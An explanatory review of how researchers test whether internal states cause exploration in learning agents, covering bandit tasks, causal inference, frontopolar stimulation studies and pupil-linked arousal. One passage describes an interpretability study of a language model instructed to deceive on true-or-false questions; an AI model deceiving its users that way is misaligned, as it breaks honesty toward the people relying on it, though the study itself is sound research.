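# Testing whether an internal state causes a learning agent to explore

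## What it means for an internal state to cause exploration

A learning agent is anything that chooses actions and adjusts its later choices to the results, such as a person, a monkey or a computer program trained on rewards. It can exploit, which means taking the option that has brought the best rewards so far, or explore, which means choosing actions that yield information about the environment, often by giving up immediate reward. For example, a diner explores by skipping a favourite restaurant to try one that has just opened, risking a bad meal for the chance of better ones later.

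Psychologists, neuroscientists and computer scientists often study this trade-off with bandit tasks, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine. The agent chooses repeatedly between a few options whose average payoffs it doesn't know, and in most versions it sees a payoff only for the option it just chose. Early in the task, a poor choice can still be worthwhile because the agent can use what it learns to choose better later, which is no longer possible on the last choice.

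An internal state is a variable inside the agent that a researcher can measure separately from the agent's behaviour. Examples include activity in a region of cortex, a reward that a program computes for itself, and a pattern in the activations of a neural network (the numbers its units pass to one another). Several such states rise when agents explore, but this correlation alone doesn't show that they cause the exploration. Changing a state can make an agent explore more or less only if the state is a cause.

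### Directed and random exploration

An internal state might cause one kind of exploration but not another, so each kind needs its own measure. In directed exploration, the agent chooses an option because it can learn more from that option. In random exploration, the agent tries other options because its choices vary, regardless of how much it can learn from them.

The standard algorithm for directed exploration is an upper-confidence-bound rule, which adds a bonus to each option's estimated value and picks the option with the highest total. The bonus is larger for options the agent is less sure about. The standard algorithm for random exploration is Thompson sampling, which treats the agent's belief about each option as a bell curve, draws one value at random from each curve, and picks the option with the highest draw. Wider curves overlap more, so the agent more often picks an option that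 looks worse.

Tomov, Truong and colleagues (2020), in *Dissociable neural correlates of uncertainty underlie different exploration strategies*, used a regression that holds both rules at once, for a bandit task with two options. Write Q(1) and Q(2) for the agent's current estimates of the two average payoffs, and σ(1) and σ(2) for the standard deviations around those estimates. Three quantities follow:

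- value difference, V = Q(1) − Q(2)
- relative uncertainty, RU = σ(1) − σ(2)
- total uncertainty, TU = √(σ(1)² + σ(2)²)

The probability of choosing option 1 is then

P(choose 1) = Φ(w₁V + w₂RU + w₃V/TU)

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability and gives 50% at zero. The weight w₁ measures the plain pull of value. A positive w₂ shifts choices toward the more uncertain option even when the two are worth the same, so it measures directed exploration. The third term shrinks as total uncertainty grows, which pulls choices back toward a coin flip, and w₃ therefore measures random exploration.

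The ratio V/TU comes from Thompson sampling. The difference between the two options' random draws is normally distributed with mean V and standard deviation TU, so the draws favour option 1 with probability Φ(V/TU). *Dopamine encoding of novelty facilitates efficient uncertainty-driven exploration* points out that this holds only for two options. With more than two, Thompson sampling no longer guarantees that the option with the highest estimate is the most likely choice, and it is no longer a purely random form of exploration.

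Tomov and colleagues ran the task on 31 people in a brain scanner. Each option was labeled safe or risky. A safe option paid the same amount throughout a block of trials, while a risky one paid amounts that varied around a fixed mean. Swapping the positions of a risky and a safe option reverses relative uncertainty (RU) without changing total uncertainty (TU), and people favored the risky option in both positions. Comparing two risky options with two safe ones changes only total uncertainty. Choices followed the value difference (V) less closely when both options were risky, though the effect was weak in this small sample (p = 0.07). The fitted weights were 0.166 for V, 0.175 for RU and 0.005 for V/TU, all clearly above zero. V and RU are measured in points and V/TU is a ratio without units, so the small third weight does not mean that random exploration was negligible. The RU weight of 0.175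 means that if two options look equally good and the standard deviation of one is two points wider, the chance of choosing the more uncertain one is Φ(0.35), or about 64%.

V, RU and TU in this regression are the values an ideal learner would hold after seeing the same payoffs. The study used brain scans to look for the internal state itself. Activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain, varied with relative uncertainty, and activity in the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, further back and higher, varied with total uncertainty. Adding estimates decoded from either region improved the regression's predictions of people's choices. The dorsolateral estimate lowered the Bayesian information criterion, where lower is better, from 6,410 to 6,359, while the rostrolateral estimate lowered it only to 6,407.

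The paper's abstract describes these uncertainties as driving exploration. A scan cannot establish that the brain signals do so, however well they predict choice. Tomov and colleagues propose testing this by disrupting the rostrolateral region to see whether w₂ falls while w₃ does not change, then disrupting the dorsolateral region to see whether w₃ falls while w₂ does not change.

### How a state can track exploration without driving it

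The most common trap is a confounder, or common cause, which is a third factor that affects both the state and the behaviour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* illustrates this with a barometer. Its reading falls before a storm, but holding the needle up would not prevent the storm, because atmospheric pressure affects both.

Exploration researchers have long had this kind of argument about foraging tasks, in which people choose between playing the gamble in front of them and searching for a better one. Kolling and colleagues interpreted activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, on the inner surface of the frontal lobes, as a signal of the value of searching. Shenhav and colleagues argued that the activity tracked the difficulty of the choice. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex*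 explains why the two are easy to confuse. While searching is worth little, any rise in its value makes people search more and also makes the choice harder, because the two options become closer in value. A pure difficulty signal would then rise with exploration without contributing to it. Over a wider range of values, Shenhav and colleagues found that activity still rose with difficulty but no longer rose steadily with the value of searching. A reply, *Multiple signals in anterior cingulate cortex*, objects that participants in that experiment were inaccurate and reluctant to search, and that a better-balanced task with proper training can separate value from difficulty. Even if the value account is right, it would remain unclear whether the activity causes people to search.

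Exploration can also cause the internal state. An agent that explores meets more surprises, so a surprise signal will rise with exploration even if it plays no part in starting it. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes a behavioural version of this effect. Participants chose which of two "tables" to learn about, and their choices correlated with their prior exposure to each table, but in the opposite direction to what an exposure-based strategy would predict. Simulated agents that followed uncertainty alone reproduced the correlation, because they kept returning to the tables that were harder to learn and so accumulated more exposure to them.

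Some signals only reflect a decision already under way. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a clear example in a vision transformer, a neural network that splits an image into patches and processes them through a stack of layers. The network's task was to count objects. They trained linear probes, simple classifiers that try to recover a variable from the network's activations. In the final layers, probes could recover the total count from the patches showing objects with over 90% accuracy. They then copied the activations of such a patch from a run on one image into a run on another image with a different count. In the final layers, this had no effect. In the middle layers, where probes recovered the count poorly, it changed the network's answer from one object to two, so relying on the probes alone would have led a researcher to the wrong layers.

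A signal may also cause one output but only correlate with another. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports an exploratory test on a language model's written reasoning. Swapping the signal strongly changed which answer the model mentioned next, but its final answer changed in 0.5% of swapped cases, compared with 0.3% with no intervention.

Sometimes the measure of exploration is wrong. Suppose a researcher counts every switch from one option to another as exploratory. Tired people press buttons carelessly, and careless presses are often switches, so tiredness will correlate with measured exploration even in people who aren't seeking information. A researcher can also mistake exploration for inattention. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* argues that many choices researchers dismiss as lapses of attention are exploratory, since they become more common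 as uncertainty grows and soon fade on trials with a sure bet.

Fitted weights can also be misleading. Witte, Thalmann and Schulz (2025), in *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality*, gave three bandit tasks to 236 people and repeated them with 175 of these six weeks later. When the team simulated choices from the model fitted to the two-option task and fitted them again, the weights on V and V/TU had a correlation of −0.79. Both terms contain V, so the fitting procedure has trouble separating them, and a state that only reduced the influence of value might look like a cause of random exploration. (*Dynamic computational phenotyping of human cognition* uses only the sign of V in the third term, which made the model easier to fit.) Directed exploration in the two-option task had a retest reliability of 0.51, which is mediocre for a measure of individual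 differences. Anvari, Billinger and colleagues (2024), in *Testing the convergent validity, domain generality, and temporal stability of selected measures*, compared eleven measures of exploration in 678 people. The behavioural measures hardly agreed with one another, although people's scores on each task were fairly stable over a month. A state that correlates with exploration in one task may therefore be related to something specific to that task rather than to exploration in general.

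### Observing a state and setting it

All these cases depend on the difference between two probabilities. P(explore | state high) is the share of steps on which the agent explores, among those where the state happens to be high. P(explore | do(state high)) is the share of steps on which the agent would explore if somebody forced the state high on every step, regardless of the state's usual causes. Judea Pearl's *Causal inference in statistics* (2009) defines "do" as a change to a set of equations, one for each variable, that describe how each variable's causes fix its value. Intervening on the state replaces its equation with a constant and leaves every other equation unchanged.

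An invented agent shows how much the two can differ. It spends half its steps in new surroundings, where it explores on 60% of steps and its state is high on 90%. It spends the other half in familiar surroundings, where both figures are 10%. Within each kind of surroundings, the state and exploration are unrelated. The counts over 1,000 steps are as follows.

| | State high | State low |
|---|---|---|
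| New surroundings | 450 steps, 270 exploratory | 50 steps, 30 exploratory |
| Familiar surroundings | 50 steps, 5 exploratory | 450 steps, 45 exploratory |
| All steps | 500 steps, 275 exploratory (55%) | 500 steps, 75 exploratory (15%) |

The agent explores on 55% of steps when the state is high and 15% when it is low, a gap of 40 percentage points. This gap arises because a high state is mostly a sign that the agent is somewhere new. Of the high-state steps, 90% fall in new surroundings, where the agent explores 60% of the time, and 10% fall in familiar ones, where it explores 10% of the time, which gives 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 10% = 55%. If the state is forced high throughout, the exploration rate in each kind of surroundings stays the same, but only half the steps fall in new ones, so the overall rate is 0.5 × 60% + 0.5 × 10% = 35%. Forcing the state low also gives 35%, so the state has no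 causal effect on exploration. *A cubical formalisation of topos causal models* (2026) works through a limiting case in which two variables copy a common cause exactly, so that seeing one makes the other certain, while setting one leaves the other at its base rate.

A second hypothetical agent has surroundings that never change. Its state is high on a random half of its steps, and the state itself sets the exploration rate, at 55% when high and 15% when low. A researcher who recorded only states and actions would find the same proportions in both agents. But forcing the second agent's state high would produce an exploration rate of 55%, and forcing it low would produce a rate of 15%. This illustrates Pearl's rule that "one cannot substantiate causal claims from associations alone", however large the sample.

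A researcher who had recorded the surroundings could calculate the 35% without intervening on the first agent. Pearl's adjustment formula takes the exploration rate at each level of the state within each kind of surroundings, then averages across surroundings, weighting each kind by its overall frequency. This method assumes that surroundings are the only common cause of the state and exploration, which observational data cannot confirm. Forcing the state removes the need to list its usual causes, provided that the forcing affects exploration only through the state.

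The philosopher James Woodward, in part with Christopher Hitchcock, developed four conditions for a "clean" intervention. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists them in general form, and they also apply to exploration. First, the intervention must fully control the state, so that new surroundings no longer affect it. Second, it must not affect exploration by a route that bypasses the state. A drug meant to raise arousal fails this condition if people explore more merely because they expect the drug to make them bold, which is a placebo effect. Third, whatever prompts the intervention must not separately affect exploration, as unfamiliar rooms would if an experimenter stimulated the brain mostly there. Random assignment addresses this problem. Fourth, the intervention must leave the other causes of exploration unchanged, except those through which the state itself acts.

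Few real experiments meet all four conditions exactly. Brain stimulation spreads to neighbouring tissue, and a change to a network's activations may disturb more than the intended variable.

### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

A successful intervention can support three claims. In a given agent and task, a state is necessary for exploration if removing it stops exploration. It is sufficient if producing it leads to exploration when the rest of the agent is working normally. The effect is specific if exploration changes and other abilities stay intact. In practice, all three are mostly matters of degree. For example, removing a state might reduce exploration by a third and slightly slow the agent's reactions.

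A state can cause a behavior without being necessary for it. *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated* (Jeurissen, Shushruth and colleagues, 2022) draws this conclusion from an experiment on four monkeys that were judging the direction of moving dots or the order of two flashes. When the team silenced part of the parietal cortex on one side of the brain, the monkeys began to avoid choosing targets on the opposite side. In most sessions this bias had almost gone after 500 trials, although recordings showed that the silenced neurons were still silent. Other tissue had presumably taken over. If the team had looked only at late trials, it would have found no effect and might have ruled the region out as a cause.

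The reverse mistake is to treat general damage as evidence that a component has a specific role in exploration. Suppose 35% of an agent's steps are exploratory and all its actions are valid. Ablating a component (removing or silencing it) cuts exploratory steps to 14% of the total, but it also cuts valid actions to 40% of steps. On the rest, the agent issues commands that the environment cannot carry out. Of 1,000 steps, 400 are now valid and 140 of those are exploratory, which is still 35%. Exploitative steps have fallen from 650 to 260, the same three-fifths drop as exploratory steps. The ablation has made the agent less able to issue valid commands without changing its balance between exploring and exploiting.

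Counting invalid output separately and running a sham control will catch most errors of this sort. A sham control is an intervention matched in size and procedure that leaves the target state alone. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) did both with a language model instructed to deceive when answering true-or-false questions. They removed small sets of features, which are directions in the model's activations identified by a second network. Removing features that a truth probe relied on and that the model's answer was also sensitive to flipped 13% to 27% of answers, depending on how many they removed. Removing an equal number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. Every answer remained a valid "true" or "false". When the team chose the features on one half of the data and tested them on the other,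 the gap between the first two sets narrowed to 12% versus 8.5%.

Four designs cover most of what experimenters do to internal states.

| Design | What the experimenter does | Necessity | Sufficiency | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ablation | Removes or silences a component or signal | Yes, if exploration falls; no fall may mean compensation | No | Only with a sham control and tests of other abilities |
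| Steering | Adds a chosen direction to a network's activations while it runs, to raise or lower what the direction represents | Partly, by steering the state down | Yes, by steering it up | Only with a matched random direction and tests of other abilities |
| Swapping states between runs | Copies the state from an exploring run into an exploiting one, or the reverse | Yes, if the exploiting run's state stops exploration | Yes, if the exploring run's state starts it | Only if the copy carries nothing but the state, and other abilities hold |
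| Retraining without the signal | Trains a new agent that never receives the signal | Yes, for learning to explore | No | Only with tests of the new agent's other abilities |

Swapping has an advantage over steering because it inserts values the network produced itself, whereas adding a direction can push activations far outside their normal range. But the copied pattern also carries everything else that differed between the two runs. In the invented agent above, this includes whatever the network had encoded about its surroundings.

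Ablation, steering and swapping are run-time tests, which change a state in an agent that has finished learning. Retraining is a training-time test, and its result can differ from theirs in either direction. An agent may need a curiosity reward to learn to search, but keep searching after the reward is removed because its network has already learned the behavior. Or an agent retrained without the signal may explore just as much by some other means, which would not show that the original agent explored without using the signal.

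## Brain stimulation and directed exploration in people

The right frontopolar cortex, which lies just behind the forehead, becomes more active when people explore. Researchers can test whether this activity contributes to exploration by disrupting the region with magnetic pulses or weak electric currents and seeing whether healthy volunteers' choices change.

Brain imaging first linked the frontopolar cortex to exploration. Daw, O'Doherty and colleagues (2006), in *Cortical substrates for exploratory decisions in humans*, scanned 14 people who chose repeatedly between four slot machines whose average payoffs drifted over time. They fitted a learning model to the choices and called a choice exploratory when the person didn't pick the machine the model rated highest. People explored on 1,515 of 4,161 trials. The right frontopolar cortex was more active on those trials, and neither reaction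 times nor switching between machines explained the difference. The team also tested whether people favored machines with more uncertain payoffs and found no evidence that they did, so the exploration in this study looked random rather than directed.

Badre, Doll and colleagues (2012), in *Rostrolateral prefrontal cortex and individual differences in uncertainty-driven exploration*, used a different task and definition of exploration. Their 15 participants pressed a button to stop a rotating clock hand, and the points they won depended on how long they waited. Exploring meant shifting towards faster or slower responses, whichever had the more uncertain payoff. In the eight participants who did this, activity in the right rostrolateral prefrontal cortex (roughly the frontopolar region) rose with relative uncertainty. A direct comparison confirmed that the effect was stronger in them than in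 the other seven. The slot-machine study had found no uncertainty bonus, but Badre and colleagues suggested that one could have been hidden because the payoffs drifted and participants behaved as if only the latest payoff from each machine mattered.

Tomov and colleagues found a link between frontopolar cortex and relative uncertainty at the exact spot that the clock study had reported (p = 0.003). But when they searched the whole brain, no frontopolar cluster was significant after correction for the number of locations tested.

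Researchers still divide exploration in different ways. In *Distinct contributions of prefrontal, parietal, and cingulate signals to exploratory decisions*, Chan, Wong and colleagues (2026) let 24 people pay either to learn more about an option already on offer or to reveal a new one. They linked the value of learning more to the intraparietal sulcus, towards the back of the brain, and the value of revealing a new option to the anterior cingulate cortex.

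### The reward-information confound and the Horizon Task

In most bandit tasks, choosing a low-value option soon becomes hard to distinguish from choosing an uncertain one, because people learn only about the options they choose and mostly choose the ones that pay well. Suppose that after 20 choices someone has played machine A 15 times and machine B five times, because A seemed better. B is now both the lower-value option and the more informative one. If the person then chooses B, they may want to learn about it or may have chosen carelessly, and frontopolar activity on that trial could accompany either. In *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random, exploration*, Zajkowski, Kossut and Wilson (2017) call this the reward-information confound.

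They avoided it with the Horizon Task, which Wilson and colleagues introduced in 2014. Each game has two slot machines with fixed average payoffs. In the 2017 version, the averages were 4 to 20 points apart, and individual payoffs varied around them with a standard deviation of 8 points. For the first four choices, the computer tells the player which machine to play. In unequal games, the player sees one payoff from one machine and three from the other. In equal games, the player sees two from each. Because the computer makes these choices, how much the player knows about a machine is unrelated to how well it pays.

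The player then gets either one free choice (the short horizon) or six (the long horizon), and knows from the start of the game which it will be. The first free choice supplies both measures of exploration:

- In unequal games, the researchers count how often people choose the machine they have seen only once. The increase from the short to the long horizon measures directed exploration.
- In equal games, they count how often people choose the machine with the lower average payoff. The increase from the short to the long horizon measures random exploration.

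Comparing horizons matters because people may like or dislike the less familiar machine for reasons unrelated to learning, such as their taste for risk. With one choice left, new information is useless, so any preference for that machine must come from something else. From the second free choice onwards, players favour the better-paying machine, which again confounds familiarity with payoff, so the main analysis uses only the first free choice.

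### Magnetic stimulation of the frontopolar cortex

Zajkowski and colleagues used transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held against the head sends brief magnetic pulses that induce currents in the brain tissue below. Their protocol delivers 600 pulses in 40 seconds and can make the tissue less excitable for up to 50 minutes. Participants started the task immediately afterwards and took 43 minutes on average to play 160 games. Each person came in twice, at least five days apart. The team stimulated the right frontopolar cortex in one session and the vertex, at the top of the head, in the other as a control. The order varied across people. Of 31 volunteers, five performed at chance in both sessions and one did not return, which left 25 with complete data.

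After stimulation of the vertex, people chose the less familiar machine more often at the long horizon than at the short one, as expected. Stimulating the frontopolar cortex reduced this increase (interaction between stimulation and horizon, F(1,24) = 4.96, p = 0.036). It made people choose the less familiar machine less often at the long horizon (t(24) = 2.62, one-sided p = 0.008) but made no difference at the short horizon (t(24) = −0.30). It had no significant effect on random exploration, either on its overall level (p = 0.36) or on its increase with horizon (F(1,24) = 1.24, p = 0.28).

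The team then fitted a model to separate information seeking from other influences, such as a habit of pressing the left button. The model's estimate R of a machine's average payoff starts at a prior mean, R₀, and moves towards each new payoff r by a fraction α, the learning rate:

new R = R + α(r − R)

The probability of choosing the right-hand machine is then

P(choose right) = 1 / (1 + exp[(ΔR + AΔI + B)/σ])

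Here ΔR is the estimated payoff of the left machine minus that of the right. ΔI is +1 if the left machine is the less familiar one, −1 if the right one is, and 0 in equal games. B is a bias towards one side, and σ is decision noise, with higher values making choices more random. A is the information bonus in points, so a person with A = 5 treats the less familiar machine as if it paid five points more than they estimate.

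The fitting method produced thousands of plausible values for each quantity. At the long horizon, the information bonus was about 4.8 points lower after frontopolar stimulation, and 99% of the plausible values for this change were negative. For the change in decision noise, 40% to 63% of the values were negative, depending on the condition, which is close to the 50% expected if stimulation had no effect.

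The 4.8-point figure needs some care because a higher prior mean can affect choices in the same way as an information bonus. Suppose the learning rate is 0.5. After one payoff, half of a machine's estimate still comes from the prior mean, but after three payoffs only an eighth does. Raising the prior mean by 8 points therefore adds 4 points to the estimate for the less familiar machine and 1 point to the other, which has the same effect on choices as a 3-point information bonus. This means that a higher prior mean with a smaller bonus, or the reverse, can fit much the same choices. There were hints of this in the results. After frontopolar stimulation, the prior mean was higher in 88% of plausible values, and the bonus was lower in 85% even at the short horizon, where information has no use.

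Comparing the two horizons largely removes the problem, because the model uses the same prior mean for both. After frontopolar stimulation, the increase in the bonus from the short to the long horizon was about 3.1 points smaller, with 94% of the plausible values for this change below zero. The task measures directed exploration by that increase, so this is the better estimate of the effect, though it is smaller and less certain than the 4.8-point drop.

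The small sample is another reason for caution. Zajkowski and colleagues first submitted the study with 15 people, and the journal *eLife* rejected it, citing the small sample and marginal statistics. They then tested 16 more people and found the same pattern in both groups. But they calculated the published p-value of 0.036 from both groups combined, including the first 15 people, whose results had already reached significance. A significant result in the new group alone would have been stronger evidence.

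### Does stimulation affect only directed exploration?

The title of Zajkowski and colleagues' paper claims a role for the region in directed "but not random" exploration, which implies that stimulation affects directed exploration more than random exploration. A significant effect on directed exploration and a non-significant effect on random exploration do not establish this, because the difference between the two effects may not be significant.

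For example, suppose stimulation lowers one measure by 10 percentage points and another by 6, each with a standard error of 4. The first effect is significant (p ≈ 0.01) and the second is not (p ≈ 0.13), but this doesn't show that stimulation affects only the first measure. The effects differ by 4 points, and if their errors are independent, that difference has a standard error of √(4² + 4²), or about 5.7. A difference this large would often arise by chance even if the true effects were equal (p ≈ 0.48).

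The same could be true of the Horizon Task results. The square roots of the two F values give t values of about 2.2 for directed exploration and 1.1 for random exploration. If stimulation reduced both, and the two reductions were unrelated across people, the standardised difference between them would have a t value of (2.2 − 1.1)/√2, or about 0.8. A proper test would compare the two changes within each person, and Zajkowski and colleagues did not report one. Tomov and colleagues made this kind of comparison in their imaging study. In the rostrolateral region, activity followed relative uncertainty significantly more closely than total uncertainty (p = 0.006). In the dorsolateral region, total uncertainty had a significant effect and relative uncertainty did not, but the difference between them was not significant (p = 0.09).

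A reviewer of the stimulation study raised the related concern that a change in random exploration might be harder to detect, because people rarely choose the lower-paying machine. Zajkowski and colleagues replied that in the control session the longer horizon increased both kinds of exploration by similar amounts, 0.71 standard deviations for directed and 0.68 for random. They argued that the study would therefore have had nearly the same chance of detecting a halving of either increase. This is a good answer to the concern about unequal power, but power may have been low for both. If people's scores in the two sessions correlated at 0.5, a study of 25 people would detect such a halving only about 40% of the time. The estimates of decision noise are better evidence that random exploration changed little, because they centre near zero.

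The result for random exploration is also evidence against a general impairment. If stimulation had made people ignore the cue that told them how many choices they had left, random exploration should also have stopped increasing with the horizon, but it still increased. Discomfort is harder to rule out. Pulses over the forehead make facial muscles twitch and can hurt, while pulses at the top of the head usually do not, so the vertex is an imperfect sham control. Zajkowski and colleagues pointed out that distracted people should have chosen the lower-paying machine more often, but the participants did not. The participants also did not take longer over their first free choice at the long horizon, as they might have if information seeking demanded extra effort that pain could disrupt. Zajkowski and colleagues accept that these checks do not fully rule out discomfort. A second stimulation site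 on the forehead would be a better control.

Something may raise or lower both directed and random exploration, even if the two rely on different brain systems. Among 277 people who played the Horizon Task without stimulation, Zajkowski and colleagues found that those who did more directed exploration also tended to do more random exploration (r = 0.29). They suggest that a common exploratory drive could set the level of both.

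### Conflicting results from electrical stimulation

Raja Beharelle and colleagues had already stimulated the same region in a study published in 2015. They used transcranial direct-current stimulation, which passes a weak current between electrodes on the scalp. Anodal stimulation should make the tissue below more excitable, and cathodal stimulation should make it less excitable. CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, an account of the project in the European Union's research database, covers this study and a follow-up. In the 2015 study, 79 people played a bandit task. They explored more under anodal stimulation and less under cathodal stimulation than under sham stimulation.

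Discomfort cannot easily explain why opposite currents had opposite effects, so this study is stronger than the magnetic one in that respect. But its bandit task left reward and information confounded, so the change could have been in directed exploration, random exploration or both. Anodal stimulation also made people's choices depend less on reward, which could happen with either kind of exploration.

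In the follow-up, the team stimulated people inside a brain scanner. Cathodal stimulation again reduced exploration, but this time anodal stimulation did too. Both currents lowered activity in the frontopolar cortex during exploration, which may explain why they had the same effect. It also shows that the name of a stimulation protocol is a poor guide to what it does to the brain. Judged by measured activity rather than the current's intended effect, the follow-up still fits the idea that lower frontopolar activity leads to less exploration. However, this explanation came after the fact, and activity also fell in several other regions.

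*No effect of preliminarily simulated cathodal HD-tDCS on the frontopolar cortex* (Timokhov, Timashkov and Zinchenko, 2025) found no effect. The researchers used a high-definition version of the method, with several small electrodes meant to focus the current on the right frontopolar cortex. In two sessions a week apart, 42 people received 15 minutes of cathodal or sham stimulation and then learned by trial and error which button went with each of three numbers. The correct combination changed every 33 to 48 trials, and three combinations recurred. The researchers classed a trial as exploratory when their model gave a probability below one half that the person's current strategy was reliable. Stimulation did not change the number of exploratory trials (p = 0.70) or the model's measure of how consistently people chose the better option (p = 0.42).

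Several differences between the studies could explain why their results disagree.

The current may have been too weak to affect the target. Timokhov and colleagues measured blood oxygen near the stimulation site with light sensors and found no change after stimulation. If the region's activity did not change, the experiment is weak evidence about whether that activity matters for exploration. An earlier null result also suggests that direct current can be less effective than magnetic pulses. Smittenaar, Prichard and colleagues had used magnetic pulses over the right dorsolateral prefrontal cortex to impair people's ability to choose by planning ahead. In *Transcranial Direct Current Stimulation of Right Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortex* (2014), they tried to improve the same ability in 22 people with anodal current and found no change. The comparison is inexact, because impairing an ability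 may be easier than improving it.

In the number task, exploring mostly meant searching memory for a combination learned earlier, while in the Horizon Task it meant sampling an unfamiliar machine. A brain region could contribute to one kind of exploration and not the other, so an effective stimulation protocol might still have produced different results in the two tasks.

Timokhov and colleagues expected cathodal stimulation to increase exploration, whereas the other studies linked reduced frontopolar activity to less exploration. They reasoned that the region keeps track of alternative strategies, so people who could not retrieve one would have to search for longer. The different prediction cannot explain the null result, because their tests would have detected a change in either direction. But it does show that we can infer little about a region's role in exploration from its name alone.

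The standardized effect on directed exploration in the magnetic study was about 0.45. A study of 42 people who each complete both conditions would detect an effect of this size about 80% of the time. A small sample is therefore unlikely to be the main reason for the null result, although small studies that reach significance tend to overstate their effects. Measurement error may matter more. When Timokhov and colleagues simulated choices using known parameter values and refitted their eight-parameter model, estimates of choice consistency were often far from the true values. People also gave more correct answers in the second session, which added variation unrelated to stimulation.

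Weak stimulation and the different task are the most likely explanations, and the existing data are not enough to distinguish between them. The magnetic study is still the best evidence that disrupting this part of the brain reduces directed exploration, but it needs to be independently replicated with the same task.

### From a brain region to an internal state

Such a replication would support a claim about the frontopolar cortex as a whole, not specifically the claim that its relative uncertainty signal drives directed exploration, because stimulation probably disrupts everything the region does. Researchers have also linked the region to the value of the best unchosen option, the reliability of alternative strategies, and the tracking of goals. *Neurons in the monkey frontopolar cortex encode learning stage and goal* (2024) adds single-cell evidence that the region carries more than one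 kind of information. The pulses can also spread to neighbouring areas involved in exploratory decisions, and can change activity in distant areas connected to the target.

Tomov and colleagues propose that magnetic stimulation made people's estimates of relative uncertainty smaller or noisier. Zajkowski and colleagues did not record brain activity, so they could not check this. Their task was also too simple to show from behaviour which signal people used, because the two machines were either equally familiar or differed in familiarity by a fixed amount. People might have estimated how uncertain each payoff was, or just counted how often they had seen each machine played and favoured the one with fewer plays.

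One reviewer suggested that the region may instead hold information about an option that a person has set aside but might return to. In this version of the Horizon Task, payoffs disappeared from the screen, so players had to remember them. Stimulation could have weakened their memory of the machine they had seen only once and made them less willing to choose it. If so, they should have avoided that machine at the short horizon too. Zajkowski and colleagues found no such change in players' choices. The fitted bonus showed a hint of one, which they attribute to the trade-off between the bonus and the prior mean. This is evidence against the memory explanation, but with a sample of 25 it is not decisive.

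Researchers could test the uncertainty signal itself by varying how many times people see each machine and scanning their brains after stimulation. If relative uncertainty drives directed exploration, the people whose uncertainty signal falls most should show the largest drop in their information bonus. That relationship should hold even after controlling for changes in the region's other signals, such as the value of the option not chosen.

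## Arousal, brain chemistry and exploration

Magnetic pulses affect whatever one patch of cortex is doing at the time, while drugs change chemical signals that reach many parts of the brain at once. Drugs are therefore a natural way to test arousal, the brain's general level of alertness. Arousal depends partly on noradrenaline (also called norepinephrine), which the cortex gets mainly from the locus coeruleus, a small cluster of cells in the brainstem.

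Aston-Jones and Cohen linked the locus coeruleus to exploration in 2005 with their adaptive gain theory, which proposed that it has two modes of firing. In the phasic mode, steady firing is fairly low, with brief bursts at important events, which helps an animal exploit what it knows. In the tonic mode, steady firing is high. Neurons across the cortex then respond more strongly to everything, including noise, so choices follow value less closely and random exploration increases. The theory therefore predicts a U-shaped relationship, in which raising the steady level of noradrenaline from low to moderate should make choices less random, and raising it further should make them more random.

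### Pupil size before and during exploration

In constant light, the pupil widens as arousal rises, so researchers can track arousal with a camera. Jepma and Nieuwenhuis (2011) measured people's pupils while they chose between four options with slowly changing payoffs. Pupils were larger before exploratory choices, and people with larger pupils explored more. Warren, Wilson and colleagues (2017) discuss this result in detail in *The effect of atomoxetine on random and directed exploration in humans*. Pupil size was related to how loosely people's choices followed value, but not to their information bonus, which suggests a link with random exploration only. However, the task was a weak test of directed exploration because it had the reward-information confound and most participants avoided uncertain options.

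*Pupil size predicts exploration through critical slowing in prefrontal dynamics* (Shourkeshti, Abbaszadeh and colleagues, 2025) followed the timing more closely. On each trial, two monkeys chose one of three targets by looking at it, and each target's chance of yielding a drink drifted over time. The team labelled 21,793 trials from 28 sessions as exploring or exploiting, using a hidden Markov model, which infers an unseen state from a sequence of choices. In this model, an exploiting monkey always picks the same target, and an exploring monkey picks any of the three with equal probability. The labels depend only on the pattern of choices, so misjudging which target is best does not by itself count as exploring.

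The monkeys' pupils were 0.23 standard deviations larger on exploratory trials than on exploitative ones. They were already larger one and two trials before exploration began, and they started shrinking as soon as it was under way. This suggests arousal might help start exploration but is not needed to sustain it. The timing also explains why the monkeys were more likely to be exploring when their pupils were very large or very small, because their pupils were small on the later trials in a bout of exploration.

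Pupil size and exploration both tend to increase after missed rewards, so the team compared the trials before exploration with runs of trials that had the same rewards but did not end in exploration. Pupils were still larger before exploration, but they grew at about the same rate in both cases, so the gradual growth did not itself predict exploration.

The difference was largest four and five trials beforehand, so the team looked for a rhythm. Pupil size rose and fell about every five trials, or roughly 15 seconds, close to the period of a natural rhythm in blood pressure. Exploration tended to begin while the pupil was growing, whereas the matched runs that did not lead to exploration tended to end in the opposite phase. Shourkeshti and colleagues suggest that missed rewards trigger exploration mainly when arousal is rising. The clustering of exploration starts within the pupil cycle was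 statistically clear but weak, at 0.075 on a scale from 0 (no clustering) to 1 (every bout starts at the same point in the cycle).

In people, pupil size can depend more on what is at stake in a choice than on whether the choice is exploratory. Barkay, Gabay and Hertz (2026), in *Pupil size response within direct and random exploration and exploitation behaviors*, measured pupils in 35 people who each played 320 games of the Horizon Task, the two-machine game used in the magnetic stimulation study. Pupils were slightly larger when people chose the lower-paying machine, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.086). When people chose the better machine, their pupils were larger if the two payoffs were close together. They were also larger if only one choice remained, although the sign of this coefficient in the main model does not match the coding the paper describes. The researchers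 interpret both effects as reflecting the value of control, which is how much a person stands to gain by thinking hard about a choice. The effect of having one choice left, if it is real, fits poorly with a simple link between arousal and exploration, because people explore less in that condition.

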